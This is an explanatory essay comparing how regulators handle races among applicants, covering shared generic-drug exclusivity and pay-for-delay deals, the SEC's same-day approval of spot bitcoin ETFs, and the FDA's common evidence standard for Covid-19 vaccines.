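Suppose a brand-name drug has sales of $130m a year, about the median in the FTC's data for drugs that first faced generics between 2003 and 2008. The FTC estimates that during the 180 days, a sole first filer that wins its patent case earns a profit equal to 31 percent of the brand's annual sales, and another 58 percent over the following 30 months. These figures are before legal and development costs. For this drug, the profits would be about $40m and $75m, or $115m in total.

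The FTC assumes that a company entering later with everyone else earns just enough to cover its development costs of about $1m. On that assumption, reaching the FDA an hour before an equally prepared rival was worth about $114m under the old rule.

Suppose both companies file on the first day under the new rule. Two generics then compete, as they do when a first filer faces an authorized generic, so the FTC's estimates for that case are a reasonable guide. Each company earns about 40 percent of the brand's annual sales, or $52m. A company gains nothing by filing at 9am instead of 4pm, but it loses $51m if it files the next day.

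If ten companies file on the first day, they might split the same $104m and get about $10m each. Their actual profits would probably be lower, because ten sellers would push prices down further than two.

| | Gain from filing an hour before a rival on the first day | Loss from filing one day late |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, two companies ready | $114m | Up to $114m |
| Shared exclusivity, two companies ready | Nothing | $51m |
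| Shared exclusivity, ten companies ready | Nothing | Up to $9m |

Lead pass-through is therefore 0 within the first day, but it can reach 180 for a company that files on the first day instead of the day after.

Sharing also only slightly reduces how much a company can expect to gain from being ready on time. Under the old rule, two companies with equal chances of being first in the queue could each expect about $58m (half of $115m plus half of $1m). Under the new rule, each gets $52m. The FDA removed the uncertainty over who would file first and the reason to camp in line, but kept most of the reward for filing on the first possible date.

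These sums apply only if the patent challenge succeeds and the brand company doesn't launch its own generic. Sharing can also attract too many applicants. A challenge costs about $6m including development, so $104m could cover the costs of up to 17 first-day filers. Seventeen filers would together spend almost all of it, mostly on separate lawsuits over the same patents.

### More first-day filers

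Companies increasingly filed patent challenges on the first possible day. The FTC counted the drugs with new active ingredients that reached their four-year date each year. In 2002, one of 17 faced a first-day challenge, compared with eight of 11 in 2008. Drugs with first-day challenges received an average of three or four applications each between 2002 and 2004, and an average of between four and 11 in the following years. A few received as many as 16.

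The FTC suggests that companies became more willing to file because each could now be sure of a place in the exclusive period. The increase was gradual, probably because generics take time to develop. But the yearly numbers are small, and seven of 19 drugs already drew first-day challenges in 2003, when the new rule was in force for only part of the year. Patent challenges in general were also becoming more common.

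Many applications for the same drug still arrive on a single day. The FDA received 25 applications to copy the blood thinner Eliquis on December 28, 2016, four years to the day after it approved the original. It received nine for the cholesterol drug Nexletol on one day in February 2024.

Memedovich, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting patent challenges for small-molecule drugs*, studied 210 new drugs approved between 2007 and 2018. Generic makers challenged the patents on 57 percent of them within a year of the first possible date. Market size was by far the best predictor of a challenge. They challenged 19 of the 21 drugs in the second-highest tenth by sales, but only five of the 21 in the lowest.

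Letting all first-day filers share the exclusive sales period probably didn't make generic makers less hurried overall. It ended the race to file hours before rivals, but companies that would have lost that race now also have a good reason to be ready on the first day.

Evidence from authorized generics also suggests that a smaller prize may not be enough to slow a race. Authorized generics became common from 2003 and roughly halved the first filer's revenue, but the number of drugs facing their first patent challenge rose from 20 that year to 39 in 2008. The FTC's break-even calculation helps explain this. For a drug with $130m in sales, a challenge is profitable if the company has at least a 4 percent chance of winning, or 10 percent if it expects an authorized generic. Halving the prize would change the decision only for small drugs or very weak cases. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that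 firms stop preempting each other once the gain is small enough, but that may take a much larger cut.

### Whether the date encourages thin applications

As with simultaneous approval, a company well ahead of the date gains nothing by rushing, but one running late has a strong reason to submit whatever it has.

The legal standard makes this easier because a company can qualify as a first applicant with an application that is complete enough for the FDA to begin a full review, even if it is not good enough to approve. More than nine in ten generic applications the FDA received in 2001 and 2002 failed to win approval in their first round of review, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Gives Boost to Generics*. That figure covers all generics and predates the shared rule, so it shows that inadequate applications were common but not that racing caused them.

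It is unclear whether sharing made applications better or worse. The 30-month limit on getting tentative approval should discourage the weakest ones, since a company that files before its application is ready can lose its exclusivity. But the limit also gives a company more than two years after filing to fix problems, which may be enough to make a hasty application worthwhile.

Another option is to reward approval instead of filing. For some drugs with too little generic competition, the FDA grants a separate 180-day exclusivity to certain companies that are first to win approval. A company that files a poor application may need another round of review and lose the exclusivity to a slower but more careful rival.

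### First filers that agreed to wait

Congress wanted cheaper drugs to reach patients sooner, but a company can file first and then delay its launch. Under the 2003 law, the 180 days of exclusive sales begin when a first applicant starts selling its generic. The FDA can't approve later challengers' generics until that period ends. A brand company can therefore keep many competitors out by persuading the first filer to wait.

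The FTC reviewed 157 patent settlements that brand companies and first filers reached in fiscal years 2004 to 2010. In 39 of them, the brand company promised not to launch an authorized generic for a time, and the first filer agreed to delay its own product. The agreed launch date averaged 37.9 months after the settlement. The drugs involved had combined sales of more than $23bn.

A brand company's promise not to launch an authorized generic is valuable to the first filer, which earns about twice as much without that competition. In exchange, the first filer delays its own launch, so the brand company keeps the market to itself for longer. Some delay would be reasonable in an honest compromise over a patent that might be valid, and the FTC doesn't object to settlements that only set a launch date. It is concerned that the promise works as a payment for extra delay. The Supreme Court ruled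 in 2013 that payments for delay can violate antitrust law, so recent settlements may differ.

The forfeiture rules don't reliably prevent this. A first applicant that fails to launch loses its exclusivity only after a set deadline has passed and, in most cases, a court has ruled against the patents. If the two sides settle, there may be no ruling.

Shared exclusivity should make these deals harder, because a launch by any first applicant starts the 180 days for all of them. The brand company would have to settle with each one or beat it in court. This was possible for Eliquis even with 25 first-day filers. The FDA approved the first two generics in December 2019, but Generics Bulletin's *First US Eliquis Generics Face Six-Year Wait* reported that settlements would keep them off the market. A federal court also upheld the patents in 2020. In December 2025, the FDA's list still showed no launch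 date.

A budget request from President Trump's first term proposed starting the 180 days when a second generic was ready for approval, instead of when the first one launched, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Gives Directions On Navigating Generic 180-Day Exclusivity Maze*. The length of the first filer's advantage would then depend on a rival's progress. If the first filer agreed to wait three years, its exclusivity could run out before it sold anything, so a brand company would have much less to gain from paying it to wait.

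## Bitcoin funds: one approval date for all applicants

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds assets such as company stock, gold or bitcoin, and investors trade the fund's shares on a stock exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must clear a new fund because the fund must register its shares before selling them to the public, and because exchanges need the SEC's consent to list unfamiliar products.

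Generic drug makers that file on the first day share a period of exclusive sales, but each launches when the FDA approves its own application. In January 2024 the SEC instead let a group of competing bitcoin funds launch on the same day. A three-day lead had decided a very similar contest just over two years earlier.

### A three-day lead in October 2021

In August 2021 the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said the agency looked forward to reviewing funds limited to bitcoin futures, which are contracts on bitcoin's future price. Several companies soon filed. A fund of this type can normally launch 75 days after it files unless the SEC objects, so the review had a fixed length and lead pass-through was about 1.

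ProShares launched the first fund on October 19. Valkyrie followed three days later. Its chief investment officer said in Blockworks' *Valkyrie’s BTF Trades $10M in First 5 Minutes* that the fund had been able to start slightly before its 75 days ran out. VanEck was delayed several times and launched about four weeks after ProShares. Invesco cancelled its fund the day before ProShares' launch, and the index provider CF Benchmarks thought it did so because it expected ProShares to keep most of the market.

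That would have been a good forecast. CoinDesk's *ProShares Bitcoin Futures ETF Wins 'First Mover Advantage'* (2021) reports the funds' assets a month after the first launch.

| Fund | Launch | Assets on November 19, 2021 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProShares | October 19 | $1.4bn | 95.5% |
| Valkyrie | 3 days later | $57m | 3.9% |
| VanEck | About 4 weeks later | $8.7m | 0.6% |

VanEck charged investors 0.65 percent a year and ProShares charged 0.95 percent. At those rates, ProShares was earning about $13m a year in fees and VanEck about $57,000.

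VanEck was partly unlucky, because Bitcoin fell about 10 percent in the week it launched, whereas ProShares had started as the price approached a record. Bad timing explains much less of Valkyrie's result, since it launched in the same week as ProShares. Valkyrie did not catch up later, and its fund held just $30m by July 2023, according to Blockworks. Given that Bitcoin's price had roughly halved since November 2021, the fund had probably attracted almost no net new money.

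If ProShares and Valkyrie would otherwise have split their combined assets equally, ProShares's three-day lead gained it 46 percentage points of market share. In Régnier and Ridley's drug data, a 34-day lead added about a third of a percentage point. The fund figure surely overstates the lead's effect, because ProShares was also the better-known company. But the two figures are so far apart that short leads almost certainly matter more for funds than for drugs.

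### Why a fund's lead can last

The two funds held much the same futures contracts, so investors had little reason to prefer the later one. The first fund also attracts traders early, and their trading draws in others because buyers and sellers can find each other quickly, which makes the fund cheaper to trade. Praluent had no such advantage, because a patient gains nothing when other patients take the same drug.

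Deborah Fuhr, whose firm ETFGI tracks these funds, told CoinDesk that the first mover takes most of the assets and trading volume, and that this had been true in the United States for many years.

Canada is a counterexample. A bitcoin fund from 3iQ and CoinShares launched there in April 2021, after its rivals, and reached C$1bn in about three weeks, the fastest in the country to do so. Blockworks' *Who Will Win the Bitcoin Futures ETF Race?* reports that two Bloomberg analysts credited its sponsors' brands. The same analysts expected a single American winner to earn billions of dollars more than its peers over its lifetime. So a lead of days can be very valuable, but a late fund with a strong enough brand can overcome it.

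### Ten years of applications

A spot fund holds bitcoin itself instead of futures. To list one, an exchange had to ask the SEC to approve a rule change, and the SEC could take up to 240 days to decide. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss made the first attempt in 2013. The SEC refused more than 20 such requests between 2018 and March 2023, mainly because it doubted that exchanges could detect fraud and manipulation in the bitcoin market.

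A company whose request failed had to start again, and companies raced by filing paperwork rather than by improving their funds. Matthew Sigel, VanEck's head of digital assets research, complained in June 2023 that the SEC had never said exactly what it wanted. In a thread quoted in Blockworks' *SEC should 'stop picking winners'*, Sigel described companies filing costly updates almost continuously, each betting that it would have an application pending when the SEC changed its mind. He put the potential revenue at several hundred million dollars.

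The last round began on April 25, 2023, when an exchange filed for a fund from ARK Invest and 21Shares, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 3* (2023). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, first applied about seven weeks later. Bitwise, WisdomTree, Invesco and Valkyrie renewed their attempts within days. BlackRock's filing included a plan to share trading data with a crypto exchange to help detect manipulation. VanEck's exchange added similar wording by the end of June. Sigel said others could immediately copy everything in BlackRock's plan.

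Companies also argued about the order of approval, and most favored the order that benefited them. Grayscale already ran a bitcoin trust with nearly a million investors and was suing the SEC for permission to turn it into an ETF. In July 2023 it asked the SEC to approve every application at once. It wrote that approving some first would give them a "prejudicial first-mover advantage", according to Kitco News' *Grayscale asks the SEC to approve all spot BTC ETF applications simultaneously* (2023). SkyBridge, an investment firm with no application in the new round, replied that the SEC had no right to delay applications that met its standards so that others could catch up, according to Blockworks' *SkyBridge ‘disagrees in the strongest terms’ with Grayscale*.

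On August 29, 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for Grayscale. The SEC had allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, and the judges found that it had not explained why it treated spot funds differently.

### The approval of January 10, 2024

The SEC approved eleven spot bitcoin funds in a single order, with three of the five commissioners voting in favor. Its staff cleared the registration documents of ten of them the same day, as the law firm Steptoe notes, and those ten could begin trading the next morning. The eleventh, from Hashdex, was an existing futures fund that later switched to holding bitcoin.

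The SEC's legal reasoning applied equally to every fund. Its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2024) relied on the close correlation between the price of bitcoin and the price of bitcoin futures, which was at least 98.4 percent in hourly data and at least 76.9 percent in minute-by-minute data. Manipulating bitcoin's price would therefore probably affect the futures market too, where a regulated exchange was already watching for fraud.

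This argument doesn't depend on the sponsor, so once the SEC had accepted it for one fund, it would have struggled to refuse the others, especially just after a court had criticized it for treating similar products differently. That may be enough to explain why the SEC approved all eleven, but not why it approved them on the same day.

The commissioners did not list fairness between sponsors among the order's reasons for acting quickly. Gensler came closest to giving it as a motive in his *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products*, where he wrote that staff were reviewing ten registration documents simultaneously, which would "help create a level playing field for issuers". He was writing about the registration documents, so the idea that the same aim determined the date of the main order is an inference, though a reasonable one.

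The legal deadlines support the inference. The SEC had to decide on the ARK and 21Shares fund by January 10, but it had until mid-March to decide on BlackRock's. It could have given ARK and 21Shares a lead of about nine weeks without missing a deadline, but it instead approved BlackRock's fund two months early.

Commissioner Mark Uyeda voted for approval but accused his colleagues of hiding their motive, which he thought was to prevent one fund from taking most of the money. All eleven applicants had submitted final changes on January 5, and the law normally requires 30 days between the publication of such changes and approval. The SEC can waive the wait for "good cause", and its order did so on the ground that the changes raised no new regulatory issues. In *Statement Regarding the Commission’s Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, Uyeda called this implausible because the sponsors had just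 replaced the usual method of creating fund shares, in which large traders hand over the asset itself, with one that accepted only cash. No other fund of this kind had such a restriction. Uyeda would have accepted the suspected motive as a good enough reason to waive the wait if the SEC had admitted it.

Peirce, who voted with the majority, argued in *Out, Damned Spot! Out, I Say!* that the SEC had created an "artificial frenzy" by refusing these funds for a decade while routinely approving similar ones. Under the normal process, funds would have arrived one by one over several years, and there might have been no large group of applicants to approve at once.

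### How the SEC equalized the dates

Ten funds were able to launch together mostly because the SEC sped up the later applications. There is little sign that it delayed the earliest application in the new round, from ARK and 21Shares. It decided on that application on the last permitted day, but it had often used all the time it was allowed. There is stronger evidence that Grayscale had to wait for others, since it had applied in 2021 and won its court case 134 days before the approval. But after the ruling, the SEC still had to reconsider Grayscale's application, and it did new statistical work before approving any fund.

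A regulator that hurries the applicants who are behind avoids SkyBridge's objection, since nobody with a finished product has to wait for a slower rival. But reviewers then have less time, and in this case they had five days for eleven sets of final changes. The evidence on FDA deadlines suggests that checks are most likely to suffer under this kind of time pressure, although no study has compared the Bitcoin fund approvals with slower ones.

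Because the SEC approved every fund on the same argument, any mistake in it also affects all of them. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, who dissented over fraud rather than timing, pointed out in *Statement Dissenting from Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* that the correlation weakens over shorter intervals and that many manipulation schemes last only minutes. If she was right, the SEC exposed investors in ten funds to this risk at once. With staggered approvals, it could have watched the first fund for a few weeks before approving the rest.

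### Competition on price and brand

No sponsor could gain an advantage by launching first, so the sponsors cut their fees before trading began. ARK and 21Shares had planned to charge 0.80 percent a year, but in the last days before trading they reduced this to 0.25 percent and then to 0.21 percent. BlackRock announced a fee of 0.30 percent and quickly lowered it to 0.25 percent, with a further discount for early investors. Several companies waived their fees for the first few months.

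ProShares had been able to charge 0.95 percent in 2021. On $1bn of assets, investors would have paid ProShares $9.5m a year, compared with $2.1m to ARK and 21Shares. Some of that difference reflects costs because, as Peirce noted, futures funds are harder to manage. But sponsors don't usually cut a fee by almost three-quarters just before launch unless they are worried about competition.

They also advertised. In December 2023, before its fund was approved for sale, Bitwise released a commercial starring Jonathan Goldsmith, an actor known from a long-running beer campaign.

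BlackRock gained most from this kind of contest. Its fund overtook Grayscale's in May 2024 and became the largest of the group. Grayscale had started with about $28bn from its old trust but charged 1.5 percent a year. It had benefited greatly for years from being first with a bitcoin product, but that didn't hold investors who could now get the same thing for a sixth of the price. VanEck's discount in 2021 would have saved only $30 a year on a $10,000 investment, while moving from Grayscale to BlackRock saved $125. A saving that large can evidently overcome an early lead.

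In 2024 the SEC also approved a group of funds holding ether, another cryptocurrency. They began trading on the same day in July, and BlackRock's again became the largest.

### The cut-off that nobody announced

A shared approval date usually makes companies race to file before the cut-off. Franklin Templeton filed in September 2023 and launched alongside ARK and 21Shares, which had applied almost five months earlier. Pando Asset filed in late November, too late to be included. In principle, the last few weeks before the cut-off mattered far more to a company than the preceding four months.

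However, the SEC never published a cut-off, so sponsors couldn't plan for one, and they didn't know in advance that it would approve everyone together. The single date therefore can't have slowed the rush of 2023, when sponsors still behaved as if being first might matter. It could influence only their later applications to launch funds for other cryptocurrencies.

### The request to restore the queue

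On June 5, 2025, VanEck, 21Shares and Canary Capital asked the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, to go back to approving funds in the order in which companies had filed. They argued that approving everyone together rewards imitators, because a large company can wait while a small one pays lawyers to work out how a new kind of fund could satisfy the SEC. The large company can then file something similar, launch on the same day and use its brand to win investors. Day (2025), in *VanEck, 21Shares Ask SEC to Reinstate First-to-File Approval*, quotes the firms as saying that filing order is "really the only way that smaller issuers can compete".

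The firms differed greatly in size. BlackRock managed $3.4tn in US exchange-traded funds at the time, nearly 30 percent of the industry. VanEck ranked tenth with $89bn, and neither 21Shares nor Canary was in the top 25.

The three firms also argued that keeping the queue would not burden the SEC, because applications arrive one at a time and can keep the same spacing through the review, according to CryptoSlate's *Stalling first-mover advantage*. To show the value of a lead, they cited ProShares, which had a three-day lead in 2021 and a market share of more than 90 percent.

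Events in 2023 support the complaint about imitation. The correlation analysis in the SEC's order started from one that ARK and 21Shares had submitted. ARK and 21Shares had amended their application five times by then, and BlackRock had amended its application once. Grayscale paid for the lawsuit that forced the SEC to reconsider. All eleven funds benefited from the analysis and the lawsuit. But the SEC gave no weight to the data-sharing plan that many companies had copied from BlackRock's exchange, and the exchanges had removed it from their applications by the end.

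Approving funds in the order they were filed would give the first applicants a smaller version of the exclusivity that generic drug makers earn by challenging a patent. Nate Geraci, president of the ETF Store, wrote that approving funds in batches encouraged large companies to copy small ones' filings, according to Markets Media.

VanEck's record weakens its case a little. In June 2023, when ARK and 21Shares were ahead of it in the queue, Sigel wanted the SEC to give all companies the same timeline. By May 2024, VanEck was first in line for an ether fund, one day ahead of ARK and 21Shares. Blockworks' *SEC should let VanEck launch its ether ETF first, firm exec says* reports that Sigel now wanted the SEC to respect the queue. He could fairly reply that the bitcoin approvals gave him reason to change his position. CryptoSlate's *VanEck intends to be first spot ETH ETF issuer* reports that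 he thought the SEC had still been "choosing winners" when it approved the bitcoin funds together in January 2024, because a few funds ended up with most of the money.

### The defense of a single date

Filing first doesn't show that a company has the best fund, or even that it came up with the idea. Approving funds strictly in the order they were filed would encourage sponsors to rush out thin applications for every cryptocurrency they could think of, much as generic drug makers camped outside the FDA to gain an hour. The pressure to do this would be strong, since a three-day lead may win a fund most of the market.

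It is also hard to say who is first when a regulator keeps refusing everyone. The Winklevoss twins applied a decade before BlackRock, but their application had failed long before 2023. Among the applications still pending, ARK and 21Shares had filed about seven weeks before BlackRock, and Grayscale had filed before all of them. A rule based on filing dates would have given a lasting advantage to whoever happened to file slightly earlier.

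Grayscale (2023) argued that the SEC exists to make companies disclose the truth to investors, and that such a regulator "should not pick winners and losers". Approving the funds together also served investors, who could choose among ten funds on the first morning, at low fees that a fund with no competitors would have had little reason to offer. According to DL News, BlackRock would probably defend batching on similar grounds, emphasizing consistency and quick access to trusted providers.

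For investors in bitcoin funds, the case for a single approval date is stronger than the case for approval in filing order. The products were nearly identical, so there was little originality to protect once the SEC had accepted the legal argument, and the price war saved customers a lot of money. Filing order is easier to justify when the first applicant has to do expensive work that others can then use for free. Even then, a regulator could reward that work directly, for example by making later applicants share its cost, without also rewarding whoever files a day earlier.

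### The listing standards of September 2025

On September 17, 2025, the SEC approved general listing standards rather than restoring the queue. The standards let exchanges list a fund without individual permission if the asset it holds meets published criteria. By then, according to the law firm White & Case (2026), the agency had moved from fighting the crypto industry in court to helping it grow. A sponsor still has to register its shares, but it no longer faces a separate review of up to 240 days.

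An asset qualifies, for example, once futures on it have traded on a regulated US market for at least six months. Every sponsor can work out that date in advance, and it is the same for all of them. It resembles the four-year date on which generic makers can first challenge a new drug's patents, except that the first fund gets no exclusive period. An asset can also qualify if an existing ETF has at least 40 percent of its value in that asset. This makes the standards partly a competitor-tracking gate, because one company's launch can make an asset eligible for other companies' funds.

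Like FDA guidance for device makers, the published standards gave all sponsors a known test to meet, so they no longer had to guess. The standards also let companies race to launch first again. Bitwise launched a fund holding the cryptocurrency Solana on October 28, 2025, one day before Grayscale and almost three weeks before VanEck, which had filed for a Solana fund in June 2024. Bitwise's fund took in several hundred million dollars in its first weeks, far more than Grayscale's.

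Bitwise launched first by a route that any of its rivals could have used. The federal government had shut down in a budget dispute, and most SEC staff were not at work. Companies normally include a clause in their registration documents that stops the documents from taking effect until the staff have finished their comments. Bitwise left it out, so its documents took effect automatically after 20 days. This was legal, and there is no evidence that it made the fund worse. But Bitwise got its lead by choosing not to wait for the reviewers, a choice that had gained nobody anything in January 2024.

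The single date removed the reward for launching a few days early, and with it much of the reason to hurry the final steps of a review. Companies competed through lower fees and advertising instead, and large ones could let others do the early legal work. Under the listing standards, early legal work matters less because the test is public, but speed in the last few weeks matters again.

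## Covid-19 vaccines: one evidence bar for all developers

The SEC gave ten bitcoin funds the same launch date. For Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, the FDA instead required the same evidence from every developer, so the dates depended on when each one had it. The companies still worked extremely fast, but none of the main American and European developers asked the FDA for clearance before its large trial had produced results.

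### What emergency authorization requires

In a public health emergency, the FDA can let people use a product it has not approved. The legal bar for this emergency use authorization is fairly low. The disease must be serious, and it must be reasonable to believe that the product may work. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

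On August 23, 2020, the FDA used this power for convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later found that senior government scientists had doubted the data, while President Trump reportedly wanted the authorization before his party's convention opened on August 24. FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn badly overstated the benefit at a White House press conference and apologized the next day. A similar mistake with a vaccine could have harmed millions of healthy people.

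The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (October 2020) asked for much more than the legal minimum. A vaccine had to reduce cases by at least 50 percent in a phase III trial, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30 percent. Companies were to track well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least a month, and the placebo group needed about five severe cases, enough to check whether the vaccine made the disease worse. The most contested request was that at least half the volunteers be followed for at least two months after their final dose.

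The agency chose two months because side effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause usually start within six weeks. It was also the shortest period that would give some confidence that protection would last. Krause and Gruber (2020), both FDA officials, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend partly on the length of follow-up. The guidance was not legally binding, but a company that ignored it could expect a refusal.

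### Pressure for an earlier date

Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that the FDA had informally explained the two-month standard to manufacturers in the summer, while they were designing their trials. The agency sent a formal draft to the White House in September. The standard made a vaccine before the November 3 election very unlikely, and officials including Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected. Hahn refused to change the draft. On September 23 Trump called it "a political move" that the White House might not approve.

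On October 6 the FDA put the same advice into briefing papers for its vaccine advisory committee without asking permission. Meadows then called Hahn to say that the White House had cleared the formal guidance. Democrats ran the subcommittee, but its account relies heavily on text messages and on testimony from Hahn, a Trump appointee. Two administration officials gave a different version at the time, saying the guidance had simply gone through review, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020).

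The two-month standard probably delayed the first vaccine by less than this argument suggests. On November 9, six days after the election, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced their first efficacy result, which showed that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. But the companies said they would not file until they reached the safety milestone later that month. They filed on November 20, so judging by these dates, the standard delayed the filing by at most 11 days.

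US deaths from Covid-19 rose from over 260,000 to over 296,000 in the 11 days between November 30 and December 11, according to the FDA. An earlier authorization would have prevented only a small share of those deaths, because doses were scarce and vaccines take weeks to protect people. The delay still did some harm, and the argument for accepting it was that a rushed vaccine could have hurt people or put them off vaccination.

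### Why nine rivals signed a pledge

On September 8, before the FDA had published its guidance, the chief executives of nine companies promised to seek clearance only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase III trial. Pfizer's *COVID-19 vaccine maker pledge* lists the companies as AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

The Wall Street Journal described the pledge as an unusual joint move to address worries that vaccines were being rushed, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*. The companies said they wanted to protect public confidence, which was also in their commercial interest. People who heard that one Covid-19 vaccine was unsafe might have refused all of them, so each company had reason to care about its rivals' testing as well as its own.

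The pledge may also have made it easier to turn down an early authorization. A company that expected a rival to accept one would have found it hard to refuse. After September 8, any signer that filed early would have broken a public promise, and the others could point to that promise if politicians pressed them to hurry. Companies further behind had another reason to sign, since only three had begun phase III trials in the United States and the pledge discouraged them from filing early.

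Signing the pledge demanded little of manufacturers, because they already knew that the FDA wanted two months of follow-up. The pledge set no penalty and no length of follow-up of its own. It referred to the requirements of regulators "such as FDA", so if the White House had forced the agency to accept one month, a company could have filed after one month without breaking the pledge. Pfizer's wait in November fits both the pledge and the FDA's standard, so it is hard to say how much difference the pledge made.

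### From a ten-day lead to a seven-day lead

The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020 (FDA authorization letter to Pfizer, 2020) and Moderna's on December 18 (Mezher, *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine*, 2020). The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) on the Pfizer vaccine and its matching memorandum on Moderna's give the dates of each review.

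| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request submitted | November 20 | November 30 | 10 days |
| Advisory committee met | December 10 | December 17 | 7 days |
| FDA authorized the vaccine | December 11 | December 18 | 7 days |
| Length of review | 21 days | 18 days | |

Each day of Pfizer's filing lead therefore became 0.7 days of launch lead on average. This is only a rough guide to lead pass-through, because one pair of vaccines is too little data to estimate the effect of filing one day earlier. The committee met on two consecutive Thursdays, and the FDA authorized each vaccine the next day. If officials were scheduling by the week, filing a day earlier could have gained a company either nothing or a full week. Moderna's review may also have gone faster because reviewers had just studied a vaccine of the same type.

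Much of the ten-day gap probably came from the dosing schedules. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart and Moderna's were a month apart, so the two months of follow-up began about a week later for a Moderna volunteer than for a Pfizer volunteer who joined on the same day.

Under the shared evidence standard, as under a review that takes longer when developers submit less evidence, developers had little to gain from skipping follow-up but still benefited from faster development. Moderna enrolled 30,000 volunteers in under three months and applied for emergency use authorization 126 days after its phase III trial began, according to dates in BioPharma-Reporter's *Moderna submits request for EUA for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

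The FDA applied its two-month standard with some flexibility. Moderna's first safety data had a median follow-up of seven weeks. The company sent data with a nine-week median on December 7, a week into the review, and the FDA decided that the two sets together met its standard. The agency acknowledged that it examined the later data less thoroughly. If it had refused to start until December 7, an 18-day review would have ended on December 25 and Pfizer's lead would have been 14 days. For Pfizer, the two-month median covered about 38,000 volunteers and left out several thousand others, many of whom had joined late.

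### Russia's early approval

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, four months before the FDA authorized Pfizer's. It had tested the vaccine on fewer than 80 people, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020), and had not begun a phase III trial. Tétrault-Farber and Soldatkin (2020), in *Putin hails new Sputnik moment*, report that a Moscow trade body for international drug companies had asked the health ministry to wait for a phase III trial. In both Russia and the United States, drug companies publicly argued for more testing while political leaders wanted faster approval.

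Paul Offit, an American vaccine expert, feared that other leaders would see Russia's decision and lower their own standards to avoid losing out, according to Manila Bulletin's *Russia's new Sputnik launch raises risks in dash for COVID shots* (2020). There is little sign of this in the United States. The FDA kept its two-month standard, and the nine companies signed their pledge four weeks after Russia's announcement. The Select Subcommittee links the White House's objections that autumn to the election.

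Sputnik V also posed little commercial threat to the companies under FDA review. Russia could not sell it in the United States without the FDA's consent, and OSW's *Russia in the global 'vaccine race'* (2020) says Russia was mainly targeting emerging markets. A foreign rival that could reach American customers without review would have put much more pressure on the FDA's evidence standard.

Britain's decision had a more visible effect. On December 2, Hahn told Meadows that the UK was authorizing Pfizer's vaccine, and Meadows summoned him and the FDA's top vaccine official to his office the same day. On December 11, Trump demanded on Twitter that the FDA release the vaccines "NOW". Hahn also recalled that Meadows called him around then and made a remark that seemed to be about Hahn's job. But the FDA had scheduled the December 10 committee meeting before Britain acted, and on the evening of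 that meeting Hahn told Meadows that the agency would authorize the vaccine, so the pressure can't have moved the date by much.

### What early approval did for Sputnik V

Russia was the first to approve a vaccine, but its rollout was slow. *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* (Mikule, Reissaar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Russia made only 2 million two-dose kits in 2020 and began mass vaccination on January 18, 2021. By the end of June, 15.5 percent of Russians had received a first vaccine dose, compared with 54 percent of Americans and 66 percent of people in the UK.

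In a December 2020 Levada Center poll of Russians, 58 percent said they were not ready to take Sputnik V. The most common reason, given by 30 percent of those who explained their refusal, was that the trials should finish first. Phase III results later put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent. Even so, a fifth of those refusing any Covid-19 vaccine in mid-2021 wanted to wait for trials to end, according to The Moscow Times (2021).

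The evidence doesn't settle whether the early approval was to blame. Levada's figures start in August 2020, the month of the approval, so they can't show whether willingness fell afterward. Russians were also the least willing of 19 nationalities, at 55 percent, to take even a hypothetical vaccine that was "proven, safe, and effective". Supply was another problem, but Mikule and colleagues doubt it was the main one, because by May 2021 more people had received a first dose of Sputnik V abroad than in Russia.

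The early start did not help with stricter regulators either. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021 and expected to decide by June. In July it was still waiting, with incomplete clinical data and "hardly any" information on manufacturing, The Moscow Times reported. The World Health Organization later paused its own review over missing data and legal procedures. More than 70 countries approved the vaccine, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, so Russia gained many customers, but mostly in countries where regulators required less.

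### Why waiting was easier for vaccine makers

The US government promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew which would work. In July 2020 it agreed to pay $1.95bn for 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech if the FDA cleared them, and in August it ordered another 100 million from Moderna. CSIS's *The Scramble for a Vaccine* reports that the government bet more than $10bn on six candidates. Moderna could therefore come second without losing its order, but a developer whose vaccine failed its trial would have earned nothing from these sales.

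Buyers also wanted every working vaccine they could get. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) expected to make up to 50 million doses worldwide by the end of the year, and Moderna expected to have 20 million for the United States, according to AHA's *Moderna to apply for FDA emergency use authorization for COVID-19 vaccine candidate*. At two doses each, that was enough for 35 million people, fewer than live in California. Pfizer could not have taken Moderna's customers in a week, so enmity was low in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model. ProShares, by contrast, took most of the market for bitcoin futures funds with a three-day lead.

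The law could have put the second developer at a greater disadvantage. As with priority review, a developer can lose access to emergency authorization once a rival has full approval and plenty of stock. In December 2020, Pfizer's vaccine had only an emergency authorization, and the FDA found that Moderna's still qualified. A developer a year behind had more reason to worry about losing this route.

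Finally, everyone could measure the main safety requirement. Companies knew about it before their large trials began, could estimate when they would meet it, and could be fairly sure that the FDA would hold their rivals to the same two months. The agency could choose that number because experience with earlier vaccines had shown how soon side effects usually appear.

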